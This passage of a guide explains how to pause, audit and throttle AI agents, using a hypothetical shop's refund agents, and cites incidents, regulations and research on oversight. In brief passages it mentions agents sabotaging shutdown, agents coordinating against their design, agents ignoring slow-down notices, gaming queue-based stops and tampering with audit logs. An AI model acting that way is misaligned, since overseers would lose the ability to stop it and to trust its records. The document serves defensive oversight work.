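A stop control can itself cause damage, as one did at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were changing the filter to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable malfunctioning rules quickly.

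The engineers had used this kill switch several times before and followed their standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule. Because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, later code still tried to read the rule's results and failed when there were none.

The change reached the whole network within seconds, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning errors. Automated alerts identified an incident after three minutes, and engineers restored service after about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the outage as a case of harm from a system designed to improve reliability.

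The shop could easily have the same bug. Its harness may rely on every refund request returning a refund number, but a refused request has none. If the code that updates the customer's file can't handle a missing number, it may crash the first time somebody pauses refunds, and end the agents' conversations too. Testing the button on emails would not reveal this.

Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually so that it can detect faults before they spread, according to its *Code Orange*. The shop can't introduce a pause gradually, so it has to test beforehand.

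Cloudflare also changed who could act in an emergency. Its engineers relied on the company's own security products to log in, so a network outage could lock them out of the tools they needed to fix it. Only a few people could use the emergency routes, which offered a limited set of tools. Cloudflare built backup routes for 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them. The shop has the same problem if its pause screen uses a login service that can fail along with the agents.

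### Drills

A drill should confirm that the agents have stopped. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and no longer have access to its systems. The article also argues for testing agents as a team, citing the July incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

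The shop could run its drill on a copy of the system with all 50 agents working and a test account in place of real money. Somebody presses pause, and engineers note when the last refund goes out. If the calculated limit is 40 seconds and the last refund goes out after 70, one of the delays in the calculation is wrong or a refund bypassed the gate. The drill should cover every scope and every tool, since Cloudflare's kill switch failed the first time it was used on a certain type of rule. It should end with a full restart that includes at least one refund in an unknown state.

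People need practice too. The organiser could secretly switch off the automatic stop, send the duty operator an ambiguous alert, and time how long it takes someone to pause the system. OpenAI's September delay suggests this drill would be at least as informative as testing the software.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the "stop" button rule and requires that the system come to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping an agent between a payment and its confirmation may not leave the system in a safe state. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the company chooses who they are.

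Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so companies should check the Act's current consolidated text for their deadline. A refund agent is probably not high-risk.

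In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still only a bill. It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems which cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
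- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The bill would also let the government order a stop. After certain serious incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Apart from these appeals, the bill sets no procedure for lifting an order so that work can restart.

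In *AI already too powerful*, Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that the government already stops AI systems without proper rules. He points to an export control directive of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. He objects that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. His bill would have regulators also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or switching its users to an earlier version. A switch like that could change the model behind the shop's agents in the middle of a conversation.

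The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July. By 5 October, the bill had cosponsors from both parties but no recorded vote, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Official security advice is more useful to a company the size of the shop, although it isn't binding. In spring 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which tells organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong. The NSA, one of the six, highlights the guidance's recommendations to introduce agents gradually and make accountability explicit (NSA, 2026).

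On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more specific advice on stopping agents. The advice is interim, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. Because stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, the NCSC also recommends controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

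For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people or groups responsible for the agents. It also suggests organisations may want to run agents only during office hours at first, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. In the shop, the office-hours limit would mean the agents run only while somebody who can pause and resume them is at work.

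## The audit record

Besides the pause record, the shop needs an audit record, which is a tamper-evident log of pauses, refusals, resumptions and actions. After a pause, the shop's manager will want to know who pressed the button and why, when the pause reached each part of the system, which refunds the gate refused, which ones went out anyway, and who restarted the agents. The pause record lacks most of this information because it covers only the pause itself.

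### What to write down

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls that many organisations follow. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, each audit entry has to establish what happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, how it turned out and who was involved. For the shop, that means logging these events:

| Event | Writer | Main fields | Question it answers |
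|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitor | What looked wrong, whom it notified and when, when they responded | How long did people take to decide? |
| Pause set | Pause service | The person's login, scope, full reason, new version number | Who paused, and why? |
| Pause received | Each gate and harness | Pause identifier, version number | When did the pause reach each part? |
| Refusal | Gate | Agent, action key, pause identifier | What did the pause hold back? |
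| Intent | Gate | Action key, amount, recipient, approval, version number | What might have gone out? |
| Outcome | Gate | Action key, result, the provider's own time | What did go out? |
| Pause lifted | Pause service | The person's login, checks completed, actions still unresolved | Who restarted the agents? |

The alert fields follow AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which recommends logging both when a reviewer received an approval request and when they answered it. A log that showed only when somebody pressed pause would hide a delay like OpenAI's in September, when a reviewer responded within minutes but the run continued for hours.

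It is easy to leave the amount and recipient of a payment out of an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the action but not details such as its recipient. If an entry reads only "refund", a reviewer can't tell from it whether the right customer got the money.

### When did the refunds stop?

Suppose the shop runs two copies of its gate, and the log for the afternoon of 4 December looks like this:

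| No. | Time (UTC) | Writer | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 14:09:57 | Gate 1 | Intent | `refund-7731-a`, $40, version 7 |
| 202 | 14:10:00 | Pause service | Pause set | `pause-8`, duty operator, all refunds and emails |
| 203 | 14:10:01 | Gate 1 | Pause received | `pause-8` |
| 204 | 14:10:04 | Gate 1 | Refusal | `refund-7740-a`, `pause-8` |
| 205 | 14:10:08 | Gate 2 | Intent | `refund-7752-a`, $40, version 7 |
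| 206 | 14:10:09 | Gate 2 | Pause received | `pause-8` |
| 207 | 15:02:10 | Gate 1 | Outcome | `refund-7731-a`, provider paid at 14:09:59 |
| 208 | 15:02:11 | Gate 2 | Outcome | `refund-7752-a`, provider paid at 14:10:11 |
| 209 | 15:20:00 | Pause service | Pause lifted | `pause-8`, deputy, no actions unresolved |

The operator pressed pause at 14:10:00, and both gates had received it by 14:10:09. But Gate 2 had sent one more refund using a cached permission, and the provider paid it at 14:10:11. The refunds therefore stopped 11 seconds after the operator pressed pause. The kettle refund, `refund-7731-a`, doesn't affect this delay because the provider paid it a second before the pause.

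Nobody could have worked this out until the gates looked up the two refunds at 15:02. Entry 208 is timed 52 minutes after the payment it describes, so the record of an outcome needs the provider's time as well as the gate's. If the provider's clock runs two seconds fast, the true stopping time was 14:10:09. NIST requires organisations to choose how precise their timestamps must be and to use universal time or a stated offset from it.

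A single log entry can disprove the claim that no refund went out after the operator pressed pause. Proving that none went out after 14:10:11 is harder, because a refund that bypassed the gate would not be in the log. Zhao argues that such a claim needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. For the shop, this is the payment provider's list of refunds. Staff should compare the two records in both directions, because a payment with no log entry means a refund bypassed the gate, and a logged intent with no payment means the refund never went through. If the provider's list is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, even if the shop's own log looks complete.

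### Intent first, outcome afterwards

The gate logs the intent before it sends a refund, and the outcome once the result is available. If it logged only the outcome, a crash just after the payment would leave no record of it, while logging only the intent would not show whether the refund went through. With both, a crash between the two entries leaves an intent without an outcome, which staff can search for.

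| When the gate crashes | What the log contains | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing the intent | Nothing | The gate never sent it |
| After the intent, before sending | Intent only | The gate never sent it |
| After sending, before the outcome | Intent only | The customer probably has it |
| After the outcome | Intent and outcome | The outcome gives the answer |

The middle two cases look the same in the log, so the gate has to treat both as unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, applies this rule whenever an action may have started, and doesn't count a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for companies' agents, also allows for effects that arrive late. If the gate looks up a refund one second after sending it, the provider may have no record because the request is still on its way.

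Joshi uses the same order of writing, and tested it by killing the harness before, during and after a tool call. After each restart, either every call had exactly one result, which could be a note that the outcome was unknown, or the conversation stayed blocked until a person settled the question. In these tests, an entry counted as written once the operating system had it, so a power cut could still erase it before it reached the disk. For refunds, the gate should wait until the entry is on disk before sending the money. This wait is usually a few milliseconds.

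*Nexus* (2026) describes an experiment on the third case in the table. An agent crashed during a six-stage task, just after an outside service had completed the third stage but before the agent could record it. Without a log, the restarted agent repeated earlier stages. With a log that stopped the task at uncertain steps, the agent did nothing further during a wait of at least 30 seconds and resumed only when the caller explicitly asked for a retry.

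The shop shouldn't leave that decision to the agent. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent completed part of a task and then carried on. About one in four continuations left a violation of the task.

### Chaining the entries

Somebody who can edit the log could remove the late refund from it. A hash chain makes this kind of change detectable. A hash function, *H*, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The log stores a hash with each entry, computed from that entry, *rᵢ*, and the previous hash:

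**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)**

The two bars join the values end to end. In a toy version, each entry is a refund amount in dollars, *H* is the remainder after dividing by 97, and the starting hash is 00.

| Entry | Amount | Previous hash joined to the amount | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0040 | 40 |
| 2 | 900 | 40900 | 63 |
| 3 | 25 | 6325 | 20 |

If a thief changes the $900 refund to $90, the second hash should be the remainder of 4090, which is 16. The log still has 63, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the break at entry 2. If the thief corrects that hash, the third one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain too. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, because with only 97 possible values the thief could easily find a false amount that gives the right hash.

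A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged, so the comparison with the payment provider's list is still necessary. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

A chain also doesn't show whether entries are missing from the end. If the thief deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes, 40 and 63, still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, detects such deletions by checking the log against a separate record of the latest hash and the number of entries. A thief with full control of the log could also change entry 2 and recompute the hashes from there on, producing a valid chain that ends in 73. Only a comparison with the separate record, which holds the original last hash, 20, would reveal the change.

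The more often the shop copies the last hash elsewhere, the fewer entries it could lose undetected. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, suggests copying it after every privileged action in high-risk settings and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The shop's 50 agents issue about 150 refunds a minute, and each refund adds two entries, so copying the hash every minute leaves up to about 300 entries exposed. Copying it immediately after each pause and resumption would also make sense.

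### Keeping the agents out of the log

The agents must not be able to write to the log or delete it. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that joint guidance from six cyber agencies lists deleted audit trails as a possible consequence when agents fail. An agent that can add entries could also log an approval that nobody gave. In the shop, only the programs in the table of events should be able to add entries, and none of them should be able to change old ones.

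The same caution applies to staff. NIST warns that people with privileged access may interfere with audit records when they are subject to the audit. NIST's optional measures include storing the log on a separate machine, using write-once media, and requiring two people to approve a deletion. The duty operator needs to read the log during a restart but does not need to administer it.

### When the log itself fails

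If the log's disk is full when an agent requests a refund, the gate can refuse the refund, which holds up a customer, or send it without a record. NIST's control for logging failures, AU-5, requires an alert to named staff within a set time but lets the organisation decide what else to do, such as overwriting the oldest entries, shutting down or ceasing to log. A stricter version requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging is available. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that this stricter version isn't in any of NIST's baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for different risk levels.

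A reduced mode suits the shop best. The gate should refuse refunds and emails that it can't log, and let agents continue to look up orders. Pausing and resuming need opposite rules:

| Request | If the log cannot record it |
|---|---|
| Pause | Take effect immediately, and add the entry later |
| Resume | Wait until the log works |
| Refund or email | Refuse |
| Look up an order | Allow |

A pause that isn't logged leaves a gap in the record, but it still stops the agents from issuing refunds. If a pause required a log entry, anyone who filled the disk could disable the pause button. Resuming without a log entry is worse than resuming late, because the agents start paying refunds again with no record of who allowed it. The people restarting the agents also need the log to find unfinished refunds.

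These rules determine the order of the pause service's steps. For a pause, it changes the pause record first and then writes the log entry. If it crashes in between, it can recreate the entry from the pause record, which includes who paused, when and why. For a resumption, it writes the log entry first, so a crash between the two steps leaves the agents paused. If a developer puts the pause and its log entry into one database transaction, which is normally good practice, a full log would cancel the pause.

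Refusing unlogged refunds lets a logging fault stop the shop's main business, which costs about $4,500 an hour in goodwill. A backup log on the gate's own disk makes this much less likely, and NIST lists an alternative log as an optional measure. At roughly 500 bytes an entry, one gigabyte holds about two million entries, or more than four days of refunds. The gate could also log its first refusal of an agent in full and only count repeats, so agents stuck in a retry loop don't fill the disk.

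### What agent traces leave out

Many agent systems already produce a trace, a record of model calls and tool calls that developers use to find bugs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that these traces omit much of what an investigator needs. It cites an earlier study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Rules that depended on the order of events then flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

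Common tracing standards do record times and tool calls. According to Shah and Kathrotia, they still leave out:

- how far the harness trusted the source of each piece of text, and how sensitive it was
- which of the user's instructions disappeared when the harness summarised a long conversation
- where an entry in the agent's long-term memory came from
- how many times the agent had used an approval
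- whether undoing a step also cleared the model server's stored state

Some of these gaps matter directly for a pause. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, automatic summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An instruction not to retry a refund could be lost this way during a long pause. The number of times an approval has been used matters at the restart, because an agent that retries or recovers from a crash can act on the same approval several times.

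In one proposed design, the harness writes a hash-chained record whenever it moves information between the model's working context, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. There are eight kinds of transfer, including tool actions, summaries and handing a task to another agent. Each record contains the time, who or what acted, the current approval and its number of uses, hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the results of any checks. Ordinary harness code writes each record because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

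Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as a reused approval or an instruction lost in a summary.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle trace (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| New records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
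| New records, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The new records identified the faulty step in only 65.0% of faulty runs without the approval and server-state fields, and in 48.3% without the fields that trace where text came from. Writing a record added a median delay of only 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 81.6 microseconds for summaries, and the average record took up 524 bytes.

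The gap between the logs is large partly because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were designed to expose, and the older formats lack the necessary fields. The results show that the extra fields can locate these faults, but not how often they occur in practice or how many other faults the records would miss. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator can't rewrite the log. None of the eight transfers is a pause or a resumption, so the shop would have to add those events itself.

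### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention pauses. Zhao points out that the article leaves open which records would prove a particular claim, so a company could comply and still be unable to show when its agents stopped.

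Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a company must also suspend a system without undue delay when it has reason to think the system may present certain risks, for example to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A log with the times of the alert, the pause and the last action would be good evidence that the company suspended the system promptly.

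*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay proposed by the European Commission. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

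Data protection law can override the six-month minimum by requiring a company to erase a customer's details sooner. Deleting the whole entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, avoids this by computing each hash from a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself. It can then erase the customer's details and log the erasure, and the chain still shows what the shop decided.

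## Automatic throttling and the use of queue depth

Some limits have to work when no operator is watching. If the shop's 50 agents start sending the payment provider more requests than it accepts, something has to slow them within seconds. Throttles do this automatically, and most of them loosen on their own once the load falls.

### Four kinds of throttle

A rate limit caps how many requests one sender can make in a given time, such as 200 refunds a minute for the whole shop. It trips when the count reaches the cap and resets as time passes. According to *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon sets such limits for each customer, with some room for short bursts, so that one customer's spike doesn't delay everyone else.

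Load shedding means refusing some new requests so that an overloaded server can finish the ones it already has. It starts automatically when the server shows signs of overload, such as slow replies or full memory, and stops when the load eases. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* recommends failing fast when a server is overloaded so that the system recovers sooner.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that has started to fail. For example, an online shop's breaker might "open" after five failed calls in a row to the payment provider, which stops the shop's software from calling. A minute later, the breaker lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the wait starts again.

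Backpressure slows the sender of work when the receiver can't keep up. In the simple version that the Amazon Builders' Library describes, a program periodically measures the backlog, lowers the intake limit as the backlog grows, and raises the limit again as the backlog shrinks.

A program outside the agent has to enforce all of these controls, because the agents in Munirathinam's tests showed no sign of slowing down after receiving a notice to do so.

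Some controls trip automatically but need a person to reset them. After Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the process, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

### How a throttle differs from a pause

| | Throttle | Pause |
|---|---|---|
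| Trigger | A measured quantity crosses a limit | A person decides to stop the work |
| Meaning | More work is arriving than the system can handle | Somebody has doubts about the work itself |
| Right response | Send less, or try again later | Save a note, stop, and don't retry |
| How it ends | By itself, when the quantity falls | An authorised person lifts it |
| Who answers for it | Whoever set the limit | Whoever pressed the button, and later whoever lifted the pause |

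A quick way to choose between throttling and pausing is to ask whether more capacity would solve the problem. If the payment provider doubled the number of requests it accepts, the shop would no longer need to slow its agents. But if the agents are sending refunds to the wrong people, more capacity would only speed up the errors, so the shop needs to pause them.

### When both write to one flag

The gate already reads a "paused" flag before every refund, so a developer who wants a throttle may be tempted to reuse that flag. Suppose a rule sets the flag when 100 large refunds are waiting for review and clears it when the number falls to 60. The reviewers review 40 an hour.

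| Time | Event | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The review queue reaches 100, and the rule sets the flag | Paused |
| 14:10 | The operator finds that earlier refunds went to the wrong people, and presses pause | Paused |
| 15:00 | The queue falls to 60, and the rule clears the flag | Running |
| 15:01 | The agents send more refunds to the wrong people | Running |

Nothing malfunctioned here. Paused agents send nothing new to review, so the pause helped drain the queue, and the rule then lifted the pause. The same thing would have happened if the operator had pressed pause first, because the rule lifts any pause that lasts long enough for the queue to drain.

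The log records that the flag went on at 14:00 and off at 15:00, but it may have no entry for the operator's press, because the press changed nothing. Someone reading the log the next morning can't tell whether a person judged the agents safe to restart or the reviewers just caught up. The opposite mistake can also happen, when an operator who has fixed a fault lifts the pause and removes a throttle that was protecting the reviewers.

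The pause and the throttle need separate records, as two overlapping pauses do. Only authorised people can change the pause record, and only the rule can change the throttle state. Adding a "set by" field to a shared record isn't enough, because the field holds one name and the second writer overwrites the first. When both the pause and the throttle forbid an action, the gate should report the pause, because an agent that receives a retry time will try again.

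### What queue depth measures

With separate records, a rule can no longer lift a person's pause. One line of code could still add a rule that stops the agents when the queue gets too long. Whether that's wise depends on what a long queue indicates.

Little's law connects depth with time. In a queue that is stable over the period in question,

**L = λ × W**

where *L* is the average number of items waiting, *λ* is the average number that arrive per hour, and *W* is the average time an item waits. In a stable queue, items leave as fast as they arrive, so the shop can use its review rate for *λ* and divide to find the wait.

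| Items waiting | Reviews per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 200 ÷ 40 = 5 hours |
| 200 | 400 | 200 ÷ 400 = half an hour |

A rule that stops the agents when the queue reaches 200 items does so whether refunds are delayed by half an hour or five hours. Most customers wouldn't notice a half-hour delay, but after five hours some will have written again or complained to their bank.

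In *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Queue, and Queues Have Dynamics*, Pan uses Little's law to calculate the number of waiting requests from their arrival rate and waiting time. If agents generate 1,200 requests for approval a day, or 50 an hour, and each waits four hours, 200 are waiting at any moment. If the number of requests triples, either the backlog grows or people have to decide much faster, but Little's law doesn't predict which.

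The law is also not useful for a queue that never settles. When 60 items an hour arrive and reviewers clear 40, the wait keeps getting longer and the average depends on when somebody measures it. The count may also be inexact. Amazon's queue service runs on many machines, and AWS's *Available CloudWatch metrics for Amazon SQS* notes that some of the service's metrics are approximate for that reason.

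### The case for treating depth as advice

Queue depth doesn't show how dangerous a situation is. In the incident used in these examples, the wrong refunds are $40 each and only large refunds go to review, so the review queue could be empty while the shop loses $600 a minute. A month later, the recall of an expensive coffee machine might bring in 300 genuine claims in one morning. A trigger based on queue depth would miss the fraud and halt the shop for the recall, at a cost of about $4,500 an hour in goodwill.

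Queue depth also falls when reviewers approve items without reading them. Suppose two reviewers spend three minutes on each item and together clear 40 an hour, while 60 arrive, so the queue grows by 20 an hour. If they start approving everything after 15 seconds, they clear 480 an hour, and a backlog of 200 disappears in about half an hour. Anyone watching only the depth would think the problem was solved. Pan suggests checking whether review times drop sharply while the approval rate stays level or rises. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly criticizes developers for judging agents mostly by speed, accuracy and throughput and treating human oversight as a separate matter.

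However, a longer queue doesn't show that people are reading carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Yet the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

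Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers got used to approving while their workloads grew. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller, so neither general leniency nor easier work explains the change well. But they didn't measure the code's quality directly, and all four main agents received updates in that time, so the code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. A manager who watched only the queue would have seen a shortage of reviewers and missed any loss of scrutiny.

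Congestion could reduce scrutiny even among reviewers who are neither tired nor careless. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who has to divide limited time between checking AI drafts and dealing with everything else in the queue. Every extra minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is higher than

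**cost of reviewer time ÷ (checking skill × loss from a missed error)**

The cost of time rises with congestion. In one of the paper's examples, skill and loss are both set to 2. When risky drafts are fairly uncommon, the cost of time settles at 0.426, and the reviewer checks any draft whose chance of error is above 0.426 ÷ 4, or about 11%. When risky drafts become more common, the extra checking and rework lengthen the queue. The cost of time then settles at 1.316, which raises the threshold to about 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error, which the reviewer would previously have checked, now goes through unchecked. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, checking time drops from about 46 minutes to 13.

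These numbers come from theory, and nobody has fitted them to real reviewers. If the mechanism is real, a long queue is a warning about the quality of the reviews. That would be a reason to relieve the reviewers, but not in itself a reason to distrust the agents.

Agents can also change the queue depth without changing the amount of work. An agent that puts 20 refunds into one approval request adds one item to the queue instead of 20. It may do this only because batching is efficient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes people responding similarly when the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008. Patent applicants made fewer claims per application but sought equally broad protection. Agents trained on records of depth-triggered stops might learn to bundle requests to avoid being stopped, which is a question for the theory of interruptible agents.

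A rule that switches agents off and on can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose it stops the agents when 100 items are waiting for review and restarts them when the queue falls to 60. If running agents add 60 items an hour and reviewers clear 40, the queue takes two hours to grow from 60 to 100, then one hour to fall back once the agents stop. The agents are therefore stopped for one hour in every three, and if the stop also covers small refunds, those refunds are delayed for no reason.

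Customers keep writing during the closed hour, so another 60 large claims are probably waiting in the inbox. If the agents work through them quickly after the restart, the queue jumps from 60 to 120 and the rule stops everything again.

### What networking learned about queue length

Internet engineers have dealt with a similar measurement problem in routers. A router holds packets in a queue when they arrive faster than the outgoing link can carry them, and it can drop some to make senders slow down. Many earlier schemes used queue length to decide when to drop packets. *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called CoDel that instead uses the time each packet has waited.

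Their reasons apply quite well to the review queue. The same number of packets means a short delay on a fast link and a long one on a slow link. Delay also depends on priority, since a long high-priority queue may empty quickly while a shorter low-priority queue hardly moves.

CoDel tracks the shortest wait in the recent past rather than the average, because a harmless burst can raise the average. If one packet got through without waiting, the queue must have emptied, so the earlier packets were only a burst. With the settings recommended for ordinary internet traffic, CoDel starts dropping packets when the shortest wait has stayed above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds.

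The shop would need a much longer window. If 100 claims arrive at nine and reviewers clear 40 an hour, the queue is empty by half past eleven, provided nothing else comes in. The next claim would then wait almost no time, so with a three-hour window the shop would need no alert. If the shortest wait in the past three hours was an hour, the team is behind. The shop should also watch the age of the oldest item still waiting, because an item nobody has picked up doesn't yet appear in the waiting times of finished reviews. AWS lists failing to measure the age of queued messages as a common mistake.

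CoDel is evidence for using waiting time as the measure, but not for leaving the response to a person, since it drops packets automatically. Like queue depth, waiting time also falls when reviewers approve without reading, so it can't detect that problem.

### The case for automatic limits

An alert only helps if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's delay in September showed. People also switch off permission requests that come too often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

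These figures concern prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about alerts. They do suggest that people pay more attention to important questions than to routine ones. An alert about the review queue might work if it went off once a month, but the operator would soon ignore one that went off every afternoon.

Meanwhile, the backlog grows. Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of a customer whose traffic suddenly jumps. An operator might need 30 minutes to respond, find the cause and fix it. If work arrives at ten times the rate the system can process, 30 minutes of arrivals take 300 minutes to process. Items can also become outdated while they wait. Pan describes a customer who disputes a charge before somebody approves the refund. If the bank has already returned the money, approving the refund pays the customer twice.

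Overloading reviewers may also reduce safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a guard that either allows an agent's action or sends it to a human reviewer, and tested it on 125 actions chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of items. After that, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each additional item until it reaches 20%.

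| Items before fatigue | Share of actions sent to review at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in the study, and the overall pattern follows from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Real reviewers might tire more slowly or recover after a break. But it is surely worse to assume that they never tire, as a shop does when it lets the review queue grow without limit.

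*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The framework also recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, the number of approvals an hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers override the agents, and how many planted errors they catch. Reviewers who clear the queue by approving items without checking them would miss many of the planted errors.

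The automatic "pause" in that framework is a throttle on low-priority agents. The recommendation doesn't specify who or what restarts them. If a rule restarts them when the load falls, the throttle and a human pause can coexist as long as they use separate records.

An automatic limit can also avoid the oscillation problem by tightening gradually. CoDel starts by dropping one packet and then drops more at shorter and shorter intervals, first 100 milliseconds apart, then about 71, then about 58, until the delay comes down. If the delay returns soon afterwards, CoDel resumes dropping packets near its recent rate. The shop could likewise lower its intake of large refunds a little at a time. In the earlier example, the on-off rule lets through an average of 40 an hour, two-thirds of 60, and a steady limit of 40 an hour would achieve the same average without stopping intake.

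### A cap on reviewers' time

Naito takes the argument for limits furthest. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes it cheap to submit more. It proposes a cap on how much time reviewers spend in each period. The backlog then follows

**Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)**

where *Qₜ* is the review time that the backlog needs at the start of period *t*, *Aₜ* is the review time that new items need, and *K* is the cap. The "max" is there because a backlog can't be less than nothing.

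The shop's two reviewers each work eight hours a day, so *K* is 16 hours. If 200 items are waiting and each takes three minutes, the queue needs 10 hours of review. The table compares two levels of intake.

| | Backlog if 20 hours of work arrive a day | Backlog if the shop admits 14 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| After day 1 | 10 + 20 − 16 = 14 | 10 + 14 − 16 = 8 |
| After day 2 | 18 | 6 |
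| After day 3 | 22 | 4 |
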